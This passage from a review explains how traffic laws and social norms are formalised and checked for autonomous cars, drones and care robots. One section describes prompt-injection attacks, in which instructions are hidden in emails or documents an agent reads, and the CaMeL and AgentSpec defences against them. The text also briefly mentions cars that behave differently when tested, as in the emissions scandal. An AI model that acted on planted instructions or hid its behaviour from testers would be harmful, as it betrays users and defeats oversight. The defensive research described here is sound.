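When many drivers break a written rule, engineers have to decide whether the formal version should follow the text, the courts or what drivers do. If the text gives a number, they should use it. On a 30 mph road, a limit derived from behaviour, set at the speed that about 95% of drivers stay below, would be nearly 40 mph. It would also change with drivers' habits. The share of cars exceeding 30 mph fell from 51% in 2018 to 43% in 2024.

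When the text of a law is vague, court decisions are the best source, though they rarely cover every case. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a court has set the minimum speed difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues apply this figure to cars because they found no other. Courts also affect definitions. Rizaldi and colleagues defined overtaking as ending with a return to the original lane, but according to Esterle and colleagues, the courts count passing a vehicle as overtaking even without that return.

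Common behaviour is most relevant when the rule itself refers to other people, as the Chinese rule about not affecting other vehicles does. Data on how hard the driver behind has to brake are useful evidence of whether a lane change affected that driver. But the data should come from traffic at similar speeds, and somebody still has to decide how much braking is acceptable.

The German rule against impeding traffic also refers to other drivers, and some definitions of it can conflict with the speed limit. Esterle and colleagues mention a version that compares a car's speed with the average speed of the vehicles around it. If most of those vehicles are speeding, a car that keeps to the limit could fail. Maierhofer and colleagues use a better definition, which avoids this conflict by comparing the car's speed with the speed it is allowed to drive. It counts the car as too slow only if it drives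 at least 54 km/h below that speed.

An autonomous car that follows the traffic rules as written will still share the road with people who don't. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that strict compliance need not disrupt traffic, because automated cars react faster than people. That is a good argument about following distance, but reacting faster does not help a car that keeps to 70 mph while many others overtake it. Engineers need recorded behaviour to predict what those drivers will do. This does not mean the car may do the same, and whether the public would want it to is a separate question.

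Drivers sometimes cannot obey a rule as written, such as a minimum speed of 110 km/h in a traffic jam. Yu and colleagues propose adding a component that would cancel violations of "non-mandatory" rules when the surrounding traffic justifies them. The drivers in the jam would then no longer count as violating the rule, but only a legislator or a court has the authority to decide which rules are non-mandatory.

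## Proving, enforcing and testing compliance

Engineers can use a formal rule to prove properties of a system before it runs, to enforce the rule while the system runs, or to search for violations in simulation. The results of all three methods depend on conditions. For example, a proof that a vehicle obeys a formula holds on the road only if the sensors describe the surroundings correctly, other road users behave as the model assumes, and the formula means the same as the law.

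### Proving an aircraft's decisions before it flies

Human pilots have to know the Rules of the Air, so a regulator may want evidence that software replacing the pilot follows them. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, examined whether model checking could provide it. The British version of the rules was about 15,000 words long, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) considers it impractical to formalise all of them. Webster and colleagues chose three that were clear, relevant to a simple flight and free of specific distances. With shorter names, they are:

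```
G (object_approaching → turning_right)
G (changing_heading ∧ near_aerodrome ∧ ¬told_otherwise
     ∧ ¬object_approaching → ¬turning_right)
G (taxiing → taxi_clearance)
```

An aircraft that meets another head-on must turn right. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. It also needs permission to taxi. The researchers wanted rules that could conflict, as the first two do when another aircraft approaches near an aerodrome. Their encoding gives priority to avoiding a collision by adding the condition "no object approaching" to the left-turn rule.

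The model consists of a decision-making program called the Executive and three other processes that send it messages: a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. It does not represent the airspace or other aircraft. The sensor unit sends alerts at arbitrary moments. The model checker SPIN tried every possible sequence of messages, and all three formulas held. The proof therefore covers every pattern of alerts, including patterns that would never occur in flight, but it does not cover an aircraft that the sensors miss.

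A follow-up from 2014, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extends the list to 23 properties. Many come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice that people expect of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it. The Executive is now a BDI agent, like the junction controller of Alves and colleagues, and the model checker runs on the program itself. The properties concern what the agent "believes", meaning the information it has stored. One of them is:

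```
G (believes(intruder) → F believes(emergency_avoid))
```

The formula requires the Executive to switch eventually to emergency avoidance if it has registered an aircraft on a collision course. It represents three rules: the duty to turn right, the commander's duty to take all possible measures against a collision, and the ban on flying dangerously close to other aircraft. But it doesn't specify a right turn or a distance, and because `F` ("eventually") sets no deadline, an aircraft that switched to avoidance after the collision would satisfy it. Webster and colleagues fill these gaps with three assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence: the sensor detects every intruder, the route planner steers to the right and around it, and the flight controls follow the route without error.

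Another property is stricter than the rule it formalises. Under the rule, an aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio may not set off for certain aerodromes if the forecast there shows poor visibility or low cloud. The formula, which has the form `G (bad_forecast_at_ramp → G waiting_at_ramp)`, would keep an aircraft at the ramp forever after one bad forecast, even if the weather cleared. The model checker confirmed this property too, because it checks the program only against the formula.

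To check the rule against flying within 500 feet of other vehicles, the researchers added a simple physical model with positions, headings and speeds, based on a manoeuvre from a flight simulator. In it, a single intruder approaches head-on at constant altitude. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, giving about a thousand cases, and the aircraft obeyed the rule in all of them. This is strong evidence about head-on encounters, but the tests did not cover two intruders or one approaching from the side.

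The model checker also found that one version of the Executive violated one of the properties, and the researchers traced the fault, corrected it and ran the check again. Finding such faults is probably the most dependable use of the method, since a fault in the decision program is worth fixing however good the sensors are. The proofs are weaker as evidence of lawful flight. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of analysis "necessary, though not sufficient".

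### Checking and repairing a plan on the road

A car can also check each plan just before carrying it out. The check covers only the next few seconds, but it uses the actual situation instead of a model written in advance. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that driving software should keep the traffic rules in one explicit place instead of scattering them through many components, as it does now. The paper claims that a car can then fully control its own compliance unless other road users break the rules.

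Their approach uses reachability analysis, which calculates every position and speed the car could have at each future moment. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². After one second it will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further on, at a speed between 2 and 13 m/s. If there is a stop line 20 metres ahead, the fastest of these states makes a violation unavoidable, because the car would need 10.6 metres to stop and have only 8.5. The program discards states in which the car breaks a rule or hits something. If none remain at some future moment, no lawful plan exists.

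Computing the exact set of states is generally infeasible, so programs calculate a slightly larger set that contains it. If the larger set is empty, no lawful plan exists, but a non-empty set does not prove that one does, so the final trajectory still has to be checked. The car also needs a fail-safe manoeuvre that it has already verified, such as stopping in its lane.

An autonomous car also has to predict how other road users might move. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, calculate all the acceptable future movements of every road user the car has detected, and of any that might be hidden. This would have helped in Harper and colleagues' overtaking video, where a dip and a bend concealed an oncoming car, because the prediction would have allowed for a car in the hidden stretch of road.

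Formal traffic rules determine what counts as acceptable, so the guarantee can fail when somebody breaks one. Drivers often do, as the German motorway recordings showed. A driver who follows too closely is fairly easy to allow for, but one who runs a red light may make a collision unavoidable. Designers can include more kinds of misbehaviour in the prediction, but the car then has fewer safe options and must drive more cautiously.

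If a plan breaks a rule, the car can repair it instead of starting again. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, do this in five steps:

1. A monitor checks the planned trajectory against rules in signal temporal logic and finds the first violation.
2. A logic solver works out which predicates would have to change, for example that the car must stand still before the line.
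3. The program finds the latest moment at which the car could leave the original plan and still comply. It keeps the plan up to that point.
4. Reachability analysis marks out the positions and speeds that would satisfy the rule, and an optimiser finds a smooth trajectory through them.
5. The monitor checks the repaired trajectory before the car uses it.

The researchers compared this method with two planners that start from scratch, using 150 scenarios from recorded German traffic:

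| Rule that the original plan broke | Repair succeeded | Optimising planner succeeded | Sampling planner succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Stopping at a stop line | 98.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| Giving way at a junction | 75.0% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

A repair took 114 milliseconds on average, fast enough for use while driving. Some repairs failed because the recording began in a situation with no lawful way out, and others because of simplifications in the method. Because of the final check, a failed repair leaves the car with no repaired plan rather than an unlawful one. Still, a quarter of the failures to give way could not be repaired, and these are the violations most likely to put the car in front of somebody with priority. Althoff and colleagues' claim of full control is therefore plausible only for a car that verifies its plans from the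 start of the journey and always has a fail-safe manoeuvre available.

Lin and colleagues also tried the method on a Volkswagen van whose planner ignored stop lines. The repaired plan made the van stop at the line, but it stayed there for about five seconds instead of the three that the formal rule required, because processing the sensor data had slowed the rest of the software. The extra wait was harmless, but a proof about a trajectory assumes that the vehicle carries it out on time, and a similar delay behind a braking car might be dangerous.

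### Learning within the rules

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. A penalty for breaking a rule makes violations less frequent but does not rule them out. Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff instead used a program that works out at each step which manoeuvres comply with their formal maritime rules. The learning system can choose only among those.

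In simulated encounters between ships, the filtered system always complied with the formal rules and never collided, even during training. Systems without the filter, including one given information about the rules, frequently broke them and collided, even after training. The guarantee comes entirely from the filter, so it covers only what was encoded. It would not cover encounters with a third ship or breaches of good seamanship.

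Filters and monitors also check only a short time ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vehicle which plans two seconds ahead may be unable to avoid a violation 2.1 seconds away. In its example, a vehicle is overtaking a long truck as they approach a no-overtaking sign. Each short plan is lawful until just before the sign, when the vehicle no longer has time to finish overtaking or drop back.

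Their remedy is to train a neural network on recorded motorway traffic to estimate how well the vehicle will follow the rules later. The planner then prefers trajectories with a high estimate, so it can move back to the right-hand lane in good time. The estimate can be wrong, so the method looks ahead but cannot guarantee compliance. It would work well with a filter, with the network choosing among plans the filter has already approved.

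### A separate adviser on the Highway Code

Manufacturers may not want to show regulators their source code, and the code of a neural network would reveal little anyway. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) therefore puts the rules in a separate program that any car can consult. The car sends the program its beliefs and intentions, and the program returns the actions that the Highway Code requires or recommends.

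The three researchers went through all 307 rules of the Code and wrote 313 Prolog rules for those that apply to autonomous cars. For example:

```
rule(r226b, standard, [visibilityClear], [],
     [must-fog_lights_off]).
```

In a standard driving situation with clear visibility, the car must turn its fog lights off. The empty brackets mean the rule does not depend on the car's intentions. Each action is labelled "must" or "should", which preserves the Code's distinction between legal requirements and advice. One query took about a thousandth of a second.

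Collenette and colleagues tested the program with two simulated cars. One followed all the advice, while the other, which they call "morally bankrupt", took only the "must" actions. Both stopped at red lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and made a right turn in front of oncoming traffic.

The researchers say that the second car was technically driving legally. This is doubtful, because the actions labelled "must" include driving with care and attention and showing consideration for others. The car did not fulfil these duties because nobody had defined them in terms it could act on. Collenette and colleagues suggest that following the "should" rules can often substitute for these duties. If so, a car may need to follow the "should" rules even to meet the legal minimum.

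The program relies on the car's reports for all its information about the road. A rule applies only if the car reports every belief on the rule's list, so a car that fails to detect a red light gets no instruction to stop. Collenette and colleagues also assume that the car isn't designed to deceive, and they mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests. The program doesn't check for conflicts between rules, so the car has to resolve them.

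The separation is still useful to an inspector. If a car logs its queries, the inspector can see whether it ran a red light because it believed the light was green or because it ignored the advice. The researchers also suggest proving that a car's controller never ignores a "must", a property that is much easier to state as a formula than "drives lawfully".

### Searching for violations in simulation

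In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) tested whether Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, obeys traffic laws. They encoded Chinese traffic laws in a language based on signal temporal logic and checked the car's behaviour against them. Most automatic tests of driving software check whether the car reaches its destination without a collision.

The program generates a traffic scenario, runs Apollo in a simulator and measures how close the car came to breaking a law. It then alters the most promising scenarios and runs them again. It also looks for different ways of breaking the same law. For example, if a law requires both fog lights and a low speed in fog, the program searches for scenarios in which the car leaves its lights off and for scenarios in which it drives too fast.

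The search found 14 different violations, and 173 of the test cases ended in an accident. Developers can replay each case, which makes this kind of evidence easier to examine than a proof. If the formula is too strict, someone watching the replay will probably notice that the car did nothing wrong. A formula that is too lenient produces no replay, so that mistake remains hidden.

The results do not show how often Apollo would break the law in ordinary traffic, because the search targets difficult situations. A search that found no violations would not show that the software complies with the law either. Perception matters less in simulation because the simulator provides every vehicle's position, but the simulated drivers may not behave like real ones.

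### When a vehicle cannot keep every rule

Sometimes every available plan breaks a rule. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a car that must give way to an ambulance, must not cross the centre line and must keep a minimum distance from obstacles. On a narrow road, the car may be unable to do all three. A planner that treats every rule as absolute then finds no solution and typically stops the car, possibly in the ambulance's way.

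One solution is to rank the rules. Huang and colleagues rank three rules for German motorways:

1. Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
2. Be in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign.
3. Do not drive faster than the traffic to your left, except in queues and similar conditions.

They put safe distance first because it directly affects collisions, and the third rule last because they think it mainly affects traffic flow.

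Suppose a truck is overtaking a coach when a car ahead in the left lane slows to 20 m/s. The coach, at 22 m/s, begins to pull ahead again, and there is a no-overtaking sign just down the road. The truck's planner has found four plans:

| Plan | Safe distance: metres too short | Sign: metres in the left lane beyond it | Passing on the right: m/s too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stay behind the car in the left lane | 0 | 200 | 0 |
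| B. Move in close behind the coach before the sign | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C. Wait for a safe gap, move right and match the coach's speed | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| D. Wait for a safe gap, move right and stay at the car's speed | 0 | 40 | 0 |

A lexicographic planner compares plans the way a dictionary orders words. It applies the most important rule first and uses each later rule only to break ties. The first rule eliminates plan B. The second eliminates plan A, because 200 metres is a larger violation than 40. Plans C and D tie on the first two rules, so the planner uses the third, which selects D.

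If the planner added up the violations, the totals would be 200, 5, 42 and 40, and it would instead choose plan B, with its dangerously short gap. Weighting the rules differently could correct this, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) notes that suitable weights vary greatly between situations and are hard to tune.

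Lexicographic problems usually take a lot of computation, since the standard method solves a separate optimisation problem for each rule. Halder and colleagues combine the rules into one number instead. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and write the levels side by side in binary, with the most important rule first. With four levels per rule, the truck's plans might look like this:

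| Plan | Levels | In binary | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 0 | 00 11 00 | 12 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 01 00 00 | 16 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 | 00 01 01 | 5 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | 00 01 00 | 4 |

An ordinary optimiser can now look for the smallest value, which again belongs to plan D. Even the worst violation of the lower rules cannot outweigh one level of the first rule.

Rounding also reduces a drawback of strict ranking. Without it, a plan that left the gap 10 centimetres too short would rank below plan A, which stays in the wrong lane for 200 metres. If 10 centimetres rounds down to zero, the plans tie on the first rule and lower-ranked rules decide between them. But the boundaries between levels affect which rule the truck breaks, so a regulator who approves the ranking should see them too.

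People may not be able to agree on how to rank every rule against every other. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) allows some pairs to remain unranked. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order of priority, and each rule gives a violation score to every possible course of events. A regulator could put safe distance above the other two rules and leave those two unranked. Plan D would still beat A and C, but the rulebook would not determine which of A and C is better. If D were unavailable, somebody would have to supply another criterion for choosing between them.

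Wu and Lyu object to fixed rankings because the right compromise can depend on the situation. They separate negotiable requirements from non-negotiable ones and first look for the smallest total violation of the negotiable requirements that makes a plan possible. They then compare alternatives by their consequences, including the risk to each road user. They calculate this risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity and the person's vulnerability, so a pedestrian counts for more than someone in a car.

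The first step adds violations together, so with the figures above it would select plan B if the safe distance were negotiable. The result therefore depends heavily on which rules are negotiable and on the units used to measure violations. Comparing consequences could correct a poor choice, and it seems to suit rare emergencies better than a fixed ranking does. For everyday conflicts, a fixed ranking has the advantage of letting regulators and other drivers know in advance what the vehicle will do.

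Neither method makes the chosen plan lawful. Under plan D the truck still spends 40 metres in the wrong lane, and a court might ask why it was overtaking so close to the sign. The manufacturer can show that the planner chose the least serious violation under a stated ranking. This may help the manufacturer, but it excuses the violation only if the law provides for that.

### Checking what language-model agents do

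Language-model agents that book flights or manage files act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. A checker can examine each request before it takes effect, much as a monitor examines a planned trajectory. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write such checks as rules with a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, when an agent tries to transfer money to someone outside the user's contacts, the checker could pause the transfer and ask the user.

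These rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots. They also made autonomous vehicles comply with every traffic law tested. When OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the rules instead, they prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios. The enforcement worked the same way in both cases, so the difference came from how the rules were written.

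Some policies depend on where information came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that defends against attackers who hide instructions in documents or emails that an agent reads. CaMeL records the source of each piece of data and checks a policy at every tool call. For example, it can stop the agent from sending a confidential file to an address that came from an untrusted email. With its security guarantees in place, it solved 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That reduction seems acceptable for actions that could do serious harm.

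*SanDRA* applies the same idea to driving. A language model receives a description of the scene and ranks possible actions, such as braking while staying in lane. The program turns each action into a temporal formula, adds the traffic rules and uses reachability analysis to reject actions that cannot satisfy both. The car takes the highest-ranked action that passes. If none passes, or if the model answers too late, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre. The model's mistakes can make the car drive badly, but the safety guarantee depends on predictions of what other road users will do, not on the model.

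Software agents avoid some of the perception problems that vehicles have, because a tool call contains the exact recipient and amount. But vague policies are as hard to check here as they were in the hospital logs. A program can easily enforce a rule that refunds over £100 need a manager's approval. If the rule allows refunds only in cases of "genuine hardship", somebody has to decide whether the customer qualifies. If the agent decides, the check depends on the judgement it was meant to control.

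## Turning social norms into checkable rules

Anyone who formalises a traffic rule starts from an official text, however vague. Most social norms have no such text, so someone has to write the norm down before formalising it. Norms also differ between groups. A man takes his hat off in a church, for example, but covers his head in a synagogue. And when people disagree about what is considerate or polite, no court can settle the question for everyone.

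*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives sample rules for a firefighting drone whose camera may film people near a building. One rule requires the drone to sound an alarm to warn anyone nearby that it is recording. Another requires it to fly home instead, because a loud alarm close to a person would be antisocial. Both rules are sensible, and no authority has decided which takes priority.

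SLEEC rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Beverley Townsend of York Law School and colleagues introduced them in 2022. Each rule pairs a trigger with a response and can have exceptions that begin with "unless". Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design the notation, and preferred it to the usual "if … else" form because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

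### From capabilities to rules

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, explain the method with a prototype home-care robot called ALMI. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook a simple pasta dish, and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The method works like this:

1. List what the robot can perceive and do. ALMI can detect a person on the floor, receive a smoke alarm and call for help. Some capabilities raise a concern, as a camera does for privacy. Others may be missing, since a robot with a duty of care needs a way to contact somebody.
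2. Choose the principles that apply, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Sources include laws, professional codes, ethical theory, religious teaching and custom.
3. Find a proxy for each principle, meaning something the robot can detect or do that stands in for it. For autonomy, the proxy is the user's assent, which ALMI recognises from speech.
4. Write the rules, with exceptions for circumstances in which the normal response would be wrong.
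5. Check the rules for conflicts, redundancy and gaps, and revise them with the people who wrote them.
6. Build the rules into the robot and verify that its design follows them.

A team may have to return to an earlier step, and should cancel the project if it cannot complete one. With shorter names, two of ALMI's rules are:

```
R2:  when smoke_alarm then call_help within 2 minutes

R3:  when person_on_floor then call_help within 4 minutes
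       unless not assents then not call_help within 4 minutes
```

If the user falls and does not assent to a call, R3 forbids one for four minutes.

### A fall followed by a smoke alarm

Each rule looks reasonable alone, but the robot cannot always obey both. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define exactly what "within" means. "Call within 2 minutes" requires a call at some moment from the trigger to the end of the second minute. "Not call within 4 minutes" forbids a call at every moment from the trigger to the end of the fourth. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent:

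```
minutes after the fall  0    1    2    3    4    5
R3 forbids a call       |-------------------|
alarm at 1: call due         |---------|
alarm at 3: call due                   |---------|
```

If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, but R3 forbids one throughout that time, so the robot has to break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the call is due by minute 5, so the robot can obey both rules by calling just after minute 4.

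More generally, if R3 forbids calls for b minutes after the fall and the alarm sounds s minutes after it, the robot cannot obey both rules when s + 2 ≤ b. The printed rule sets b to four, so the conflict arises whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall.

The accompanying prose in Calinescu and colleagues' paper gives different figures. It describes a three-minute ban and says the conflict can occur at any time in the three minutes after the fall, but a ban of that length would cause a conflict only during the first minute. The rules conflict on either figure, but the error shows that checking the formal rules does not check the explanation that most people will read.

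Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. When the alarm follows the fall, the deadline for calling, s + 2, is then always later than the end of the ban, so the robot can wait and still call in time. The change may not help if the alarm comes first. For example, if the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called, it has only 30 seconds left, all within the one-minute ban.

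Giving the smoke alarm priority over R3 would remove the conflict in both cases. The researchers describe such a priority for the software that controls the running robot, but the printed rules omit it. Priority would also keep the full four-minute ban when there is no fire. Under the shorter ban, the robot may call against a conscious user's wishes after one minute. Any ban shorter than two minutes would resolve the conflict after a fall, so the logic does not determine how long the robot should respect a refusal.

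R3 has another fault, which concerns a user who is unconscious. Such a person cannot assent, so the rule forbids a call for four minutes just when help is most urgent. The cause is that "not assents" is true both when the user refuses and when the user does not answer. The Nationality Act program had a similar difficulty with babies whose parents were unknown. The revised rule separates the two cases:

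```
R3': when person_on_floor then call_help within 4 minutes
       unless (not assents and responsive)
       then not call_help within 1 minute
```

The robot now needs a new capability. It might ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response.

### What the checking methods can find

Getir Yaman and colleagues found the conflict between the fall and the smoke alarm using tock-CSP, a notation that describes systems as processes exchanging events. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker compares the rules in pairs, looking for two that no robot could always both obey. They chose tock-CSP because it can also describe the robot's design, so engineers can check the design against the rules.

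Calinescu and colleagues show the second kind of check with a faulty design in which ALMI finishes its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produces a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. Three tocks pass before the robot abandons the task, and two more pass before it establishes the user's assent and calls for help. If each tock is one minute, the robot calls after five minutes instead of four.

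LEGOS, a satisfiability checker, exposed the problem with the unconscious user. It considers all the rules together and searches for a course of events that meets a list of logical conditions. It can also check the rules against what the robot must be able to do or must never do. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although the designers want it to stay for at least 30. LEGOS can miss some conflicts that arise only in particular situations, so the rules may still conflict even if it reports no problems.

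Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use ordinary classical logic instead. Their example is a nursing-home robot that must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. A further exception has it open them after all if the user is highly distressed. The translation is:

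```
asked ∧ dressed → open
asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → refuse ∧ explain
asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open
```

Standard software can then derive the robot's duty from its sensor readings, but somebody still has to decide how much distress counts as high. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, but somebody also has to define the degrees of truth.

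Mirani's *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* translates SLEEC rules into Datalog, a relative of Prolog designed for working with sets of data. The program infers the robot's duties, and a monitor reports a violation when the robot does not carry one out.

| Method | What it can find | Time limits | Use with the robot itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| tock-CSP | Conflicts and redundancy between pairs of rules | Yes | Checks a model of its design |
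| LEGOS | Conflicts, redundancy, gaps and excessive restrictions in the whole set | Yes | None |
| Classical logic | Inconsistent rules, and the duties that follow from sensor readings | No | Derives duties during operation |
| Datalog | The duties that follow, and failures to perform them | Not yet | Derives duties and monitors them |

The ALMI conflict depends entirely on timing, so the last two methods could not represent it. Those methods suit a robot that needs to decide quickly what to do, while the first two are better for finding mistakes before anyone builds the robot.

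### Two meanings of "unless"

The methods also differ in how they interpret a series of exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet. In shortened form, one of them is:

```
if not_exercising then show_next_exercise after 1 minute
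  unless too_few_repetitions then encourage
  unless already_encouraged then ask_user
  unless physical_problem then suspend_session and alert_nurse
```

De Sanctis and colleagues follow the classical-logic translation, in which an exception applies only if the conditions of all earlier exceptions also hold. Suppose a patient completes every repetition but is in pain. Under this translation, the condition about too few repetitions is false, so the robot ignores the remaining exceptions and shows the next exercise. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the outermost exception whose condition is true takes effect, so the robot would suspend the session and alert a nurse.

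Mirani mentions both ways of grouping the exceptions and calls them computationally equivalent, but here they produce different duties. De Sanctis and colleagues defend their order as proportionate because the robot encourages a tired patient before it interrupts the session. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But a nurse who read the rule would probably expect pain to stop the exercise, regardless of the number of repetitions.

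The researchers tested their enforcement software in 750 randomly generated situations, and it chose the expected response every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. But the expected responses were based on the same interpretation of "unless" as the software, so the tests could not show whether a nurse might read the rule differently. A better test would be to ask people who know the patients what the robot should do in a few dozen situations, and compare their answers with the program's.

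### Problems found in nine systems

Feng and colleagues report the largest set of case studies, with 233 rules for nine systems and between 15 and 39 rules for each. The systems include a dressing robot, a drone that detects tree diseases, software that directs patients in an emergency department, a system that monitors drivers' attention, and ALMI. One or two technical people worked with up to four others on each set of rules, and they reviewed the rules by hand before running LEGOS.

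The checker still found 20 conflicts that arise in particular situations, 8 redundant rules and 2 cases in which the rules stopped a system from doing its job. It also found 38 genuine gaps, where a system could obey every rule and still do something its stakeholders considered harmful. Another 6 reported gaps were false alarms. The genuine problems total 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives 40 for what appears to be the same set of rules.

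Whatever the exact total, more than half the problems were gaps, and the most common repair was to add a rule. Gaps are therefore a bigger weakness than contradictions in rules that careful people have already reviewed. The checker can find a gap only if somebody has described the harmful behaviour it should look for, so it misses harms that nobody thought of.

The eight stakeholders were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All were co-authors of the paper, but none had developed the checker. The list contains no patients, carers or other users. For ALMI, potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define what the robot should do, but that is different from deciding which norms should constrain it.

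People without technical training also need to understand what a checker reports. In Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues' *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer compared two versions of the tool. The older version's report on an ALMI conflict listed 15 sensor readings, but the participants used only three. The new version showed only those three, and all four participants worked faster with it, partly because it also completed code for them. The trial is too small to show how much time the tool would save in general.

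Language models can also help with this. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses one to explain a model checker's counterexamples in ordinary language. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes using language models to suggest links that people take for granted between capabilities. Such links matter because a checker uses only what is stated explicitly. De Sanctis and colleagues, for example, had to specify that their robot must never open and close a door at the same time.

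### Asking people which rules should yield

Researchers can ask the people who will use a system or live alongside it how it should behave, instead of relying on experts. In *Law and Order*, Stampf, Knuth and colleagues showed 49 Germans videos of an automated car that obeyed the law to its passenger's disadvantage. The participants said how the car should behave and how they themselves would drive.

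| What the car did | Wanted the car to act differently | Would drive differently themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a waiting friend in a no-stopping zone and parked 100 metres further on | 17 | 37 |
| Kept to 60 km/h while others overtook | 10 | 32 |
| Kept its distance while others cut into the gap | 12 | 35 |

Most participants wanted the car to obey the law but would have broken it themselves. At least half also said they would take over from the car, and about three-quarters would do so to collect the friend. People may accept a norm for machines that they do not follow themselves, which is a good reason not to derive a car's norms from recorded driving, in which many people break written rules.

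The participants were mostly young, and some may have given the answer they thought respectable. A second study tested how a car should handle a passenger's unlawful request by putting 30 people in a virtual-reality car and asking them to pick up a man in a no-stopping zone. When a passenger told the car to stop there, it did one of three things: offered to hand over control, asked whether it should stop anyway, or refused and looked for a legal space. Participants reported more conflict with the car under all three approaches than when driving manually, but neither conflict nor trust differed significantly between the approaches. A manufacturer that chooses refusal may therefore lose little goodwill, although 30 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

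In a 2021 study, "The Reasonable Crowd", Bassam Helou and colleagues showed people pairs of drives through the same traffic scene, using 92 scenes in all, and asked which drive they preferred. They compared the answers with a rulebook of the kind that Censi and colleagues proposed, which ranked 14 driving rules that experts had written without seeing the answers. The degree to which each drive broke the rules was enough to predict most of the preferences, and the remaining disagreements pointed to rules that needed changing or adding.

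Asking people to choose between two drives is a practical way to test a ranking of rules, because it is much easier than asking them to rank 14 abstract principles. But a preference for one drive over another does not show that either is acceptable. A majority might prefer a manoeuvre that saves passengers time but puts a cyclist at slightly more risk.

In 2018, before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted the public on when an automated vehicle may break a rule. They asked whether a vehicle should ever mount the pavement, for example to avoid a collision or let an emergency vehicle pass. They also asked whether it might exceed the speed limit within the tolerance police already allow, or edge forward through pedestrians blocking its way.

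These questions need different kinds of answers. A formal rule can include making way for an ambulance as an ordinary exception. A speed tolerance is more troublesome, because writing it into software turns police leniency into permission to speed. A car that always waits for pedestrians could be stuck for as long as people keep stepping out, while one that edges forward threatens them. A consultation is a good way to collect such arguments, including from groups that represent pedestrians, but it is a poor measure of public opinion because people choose whether to respond.

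### Whose norms, and whether assent captures autonomy

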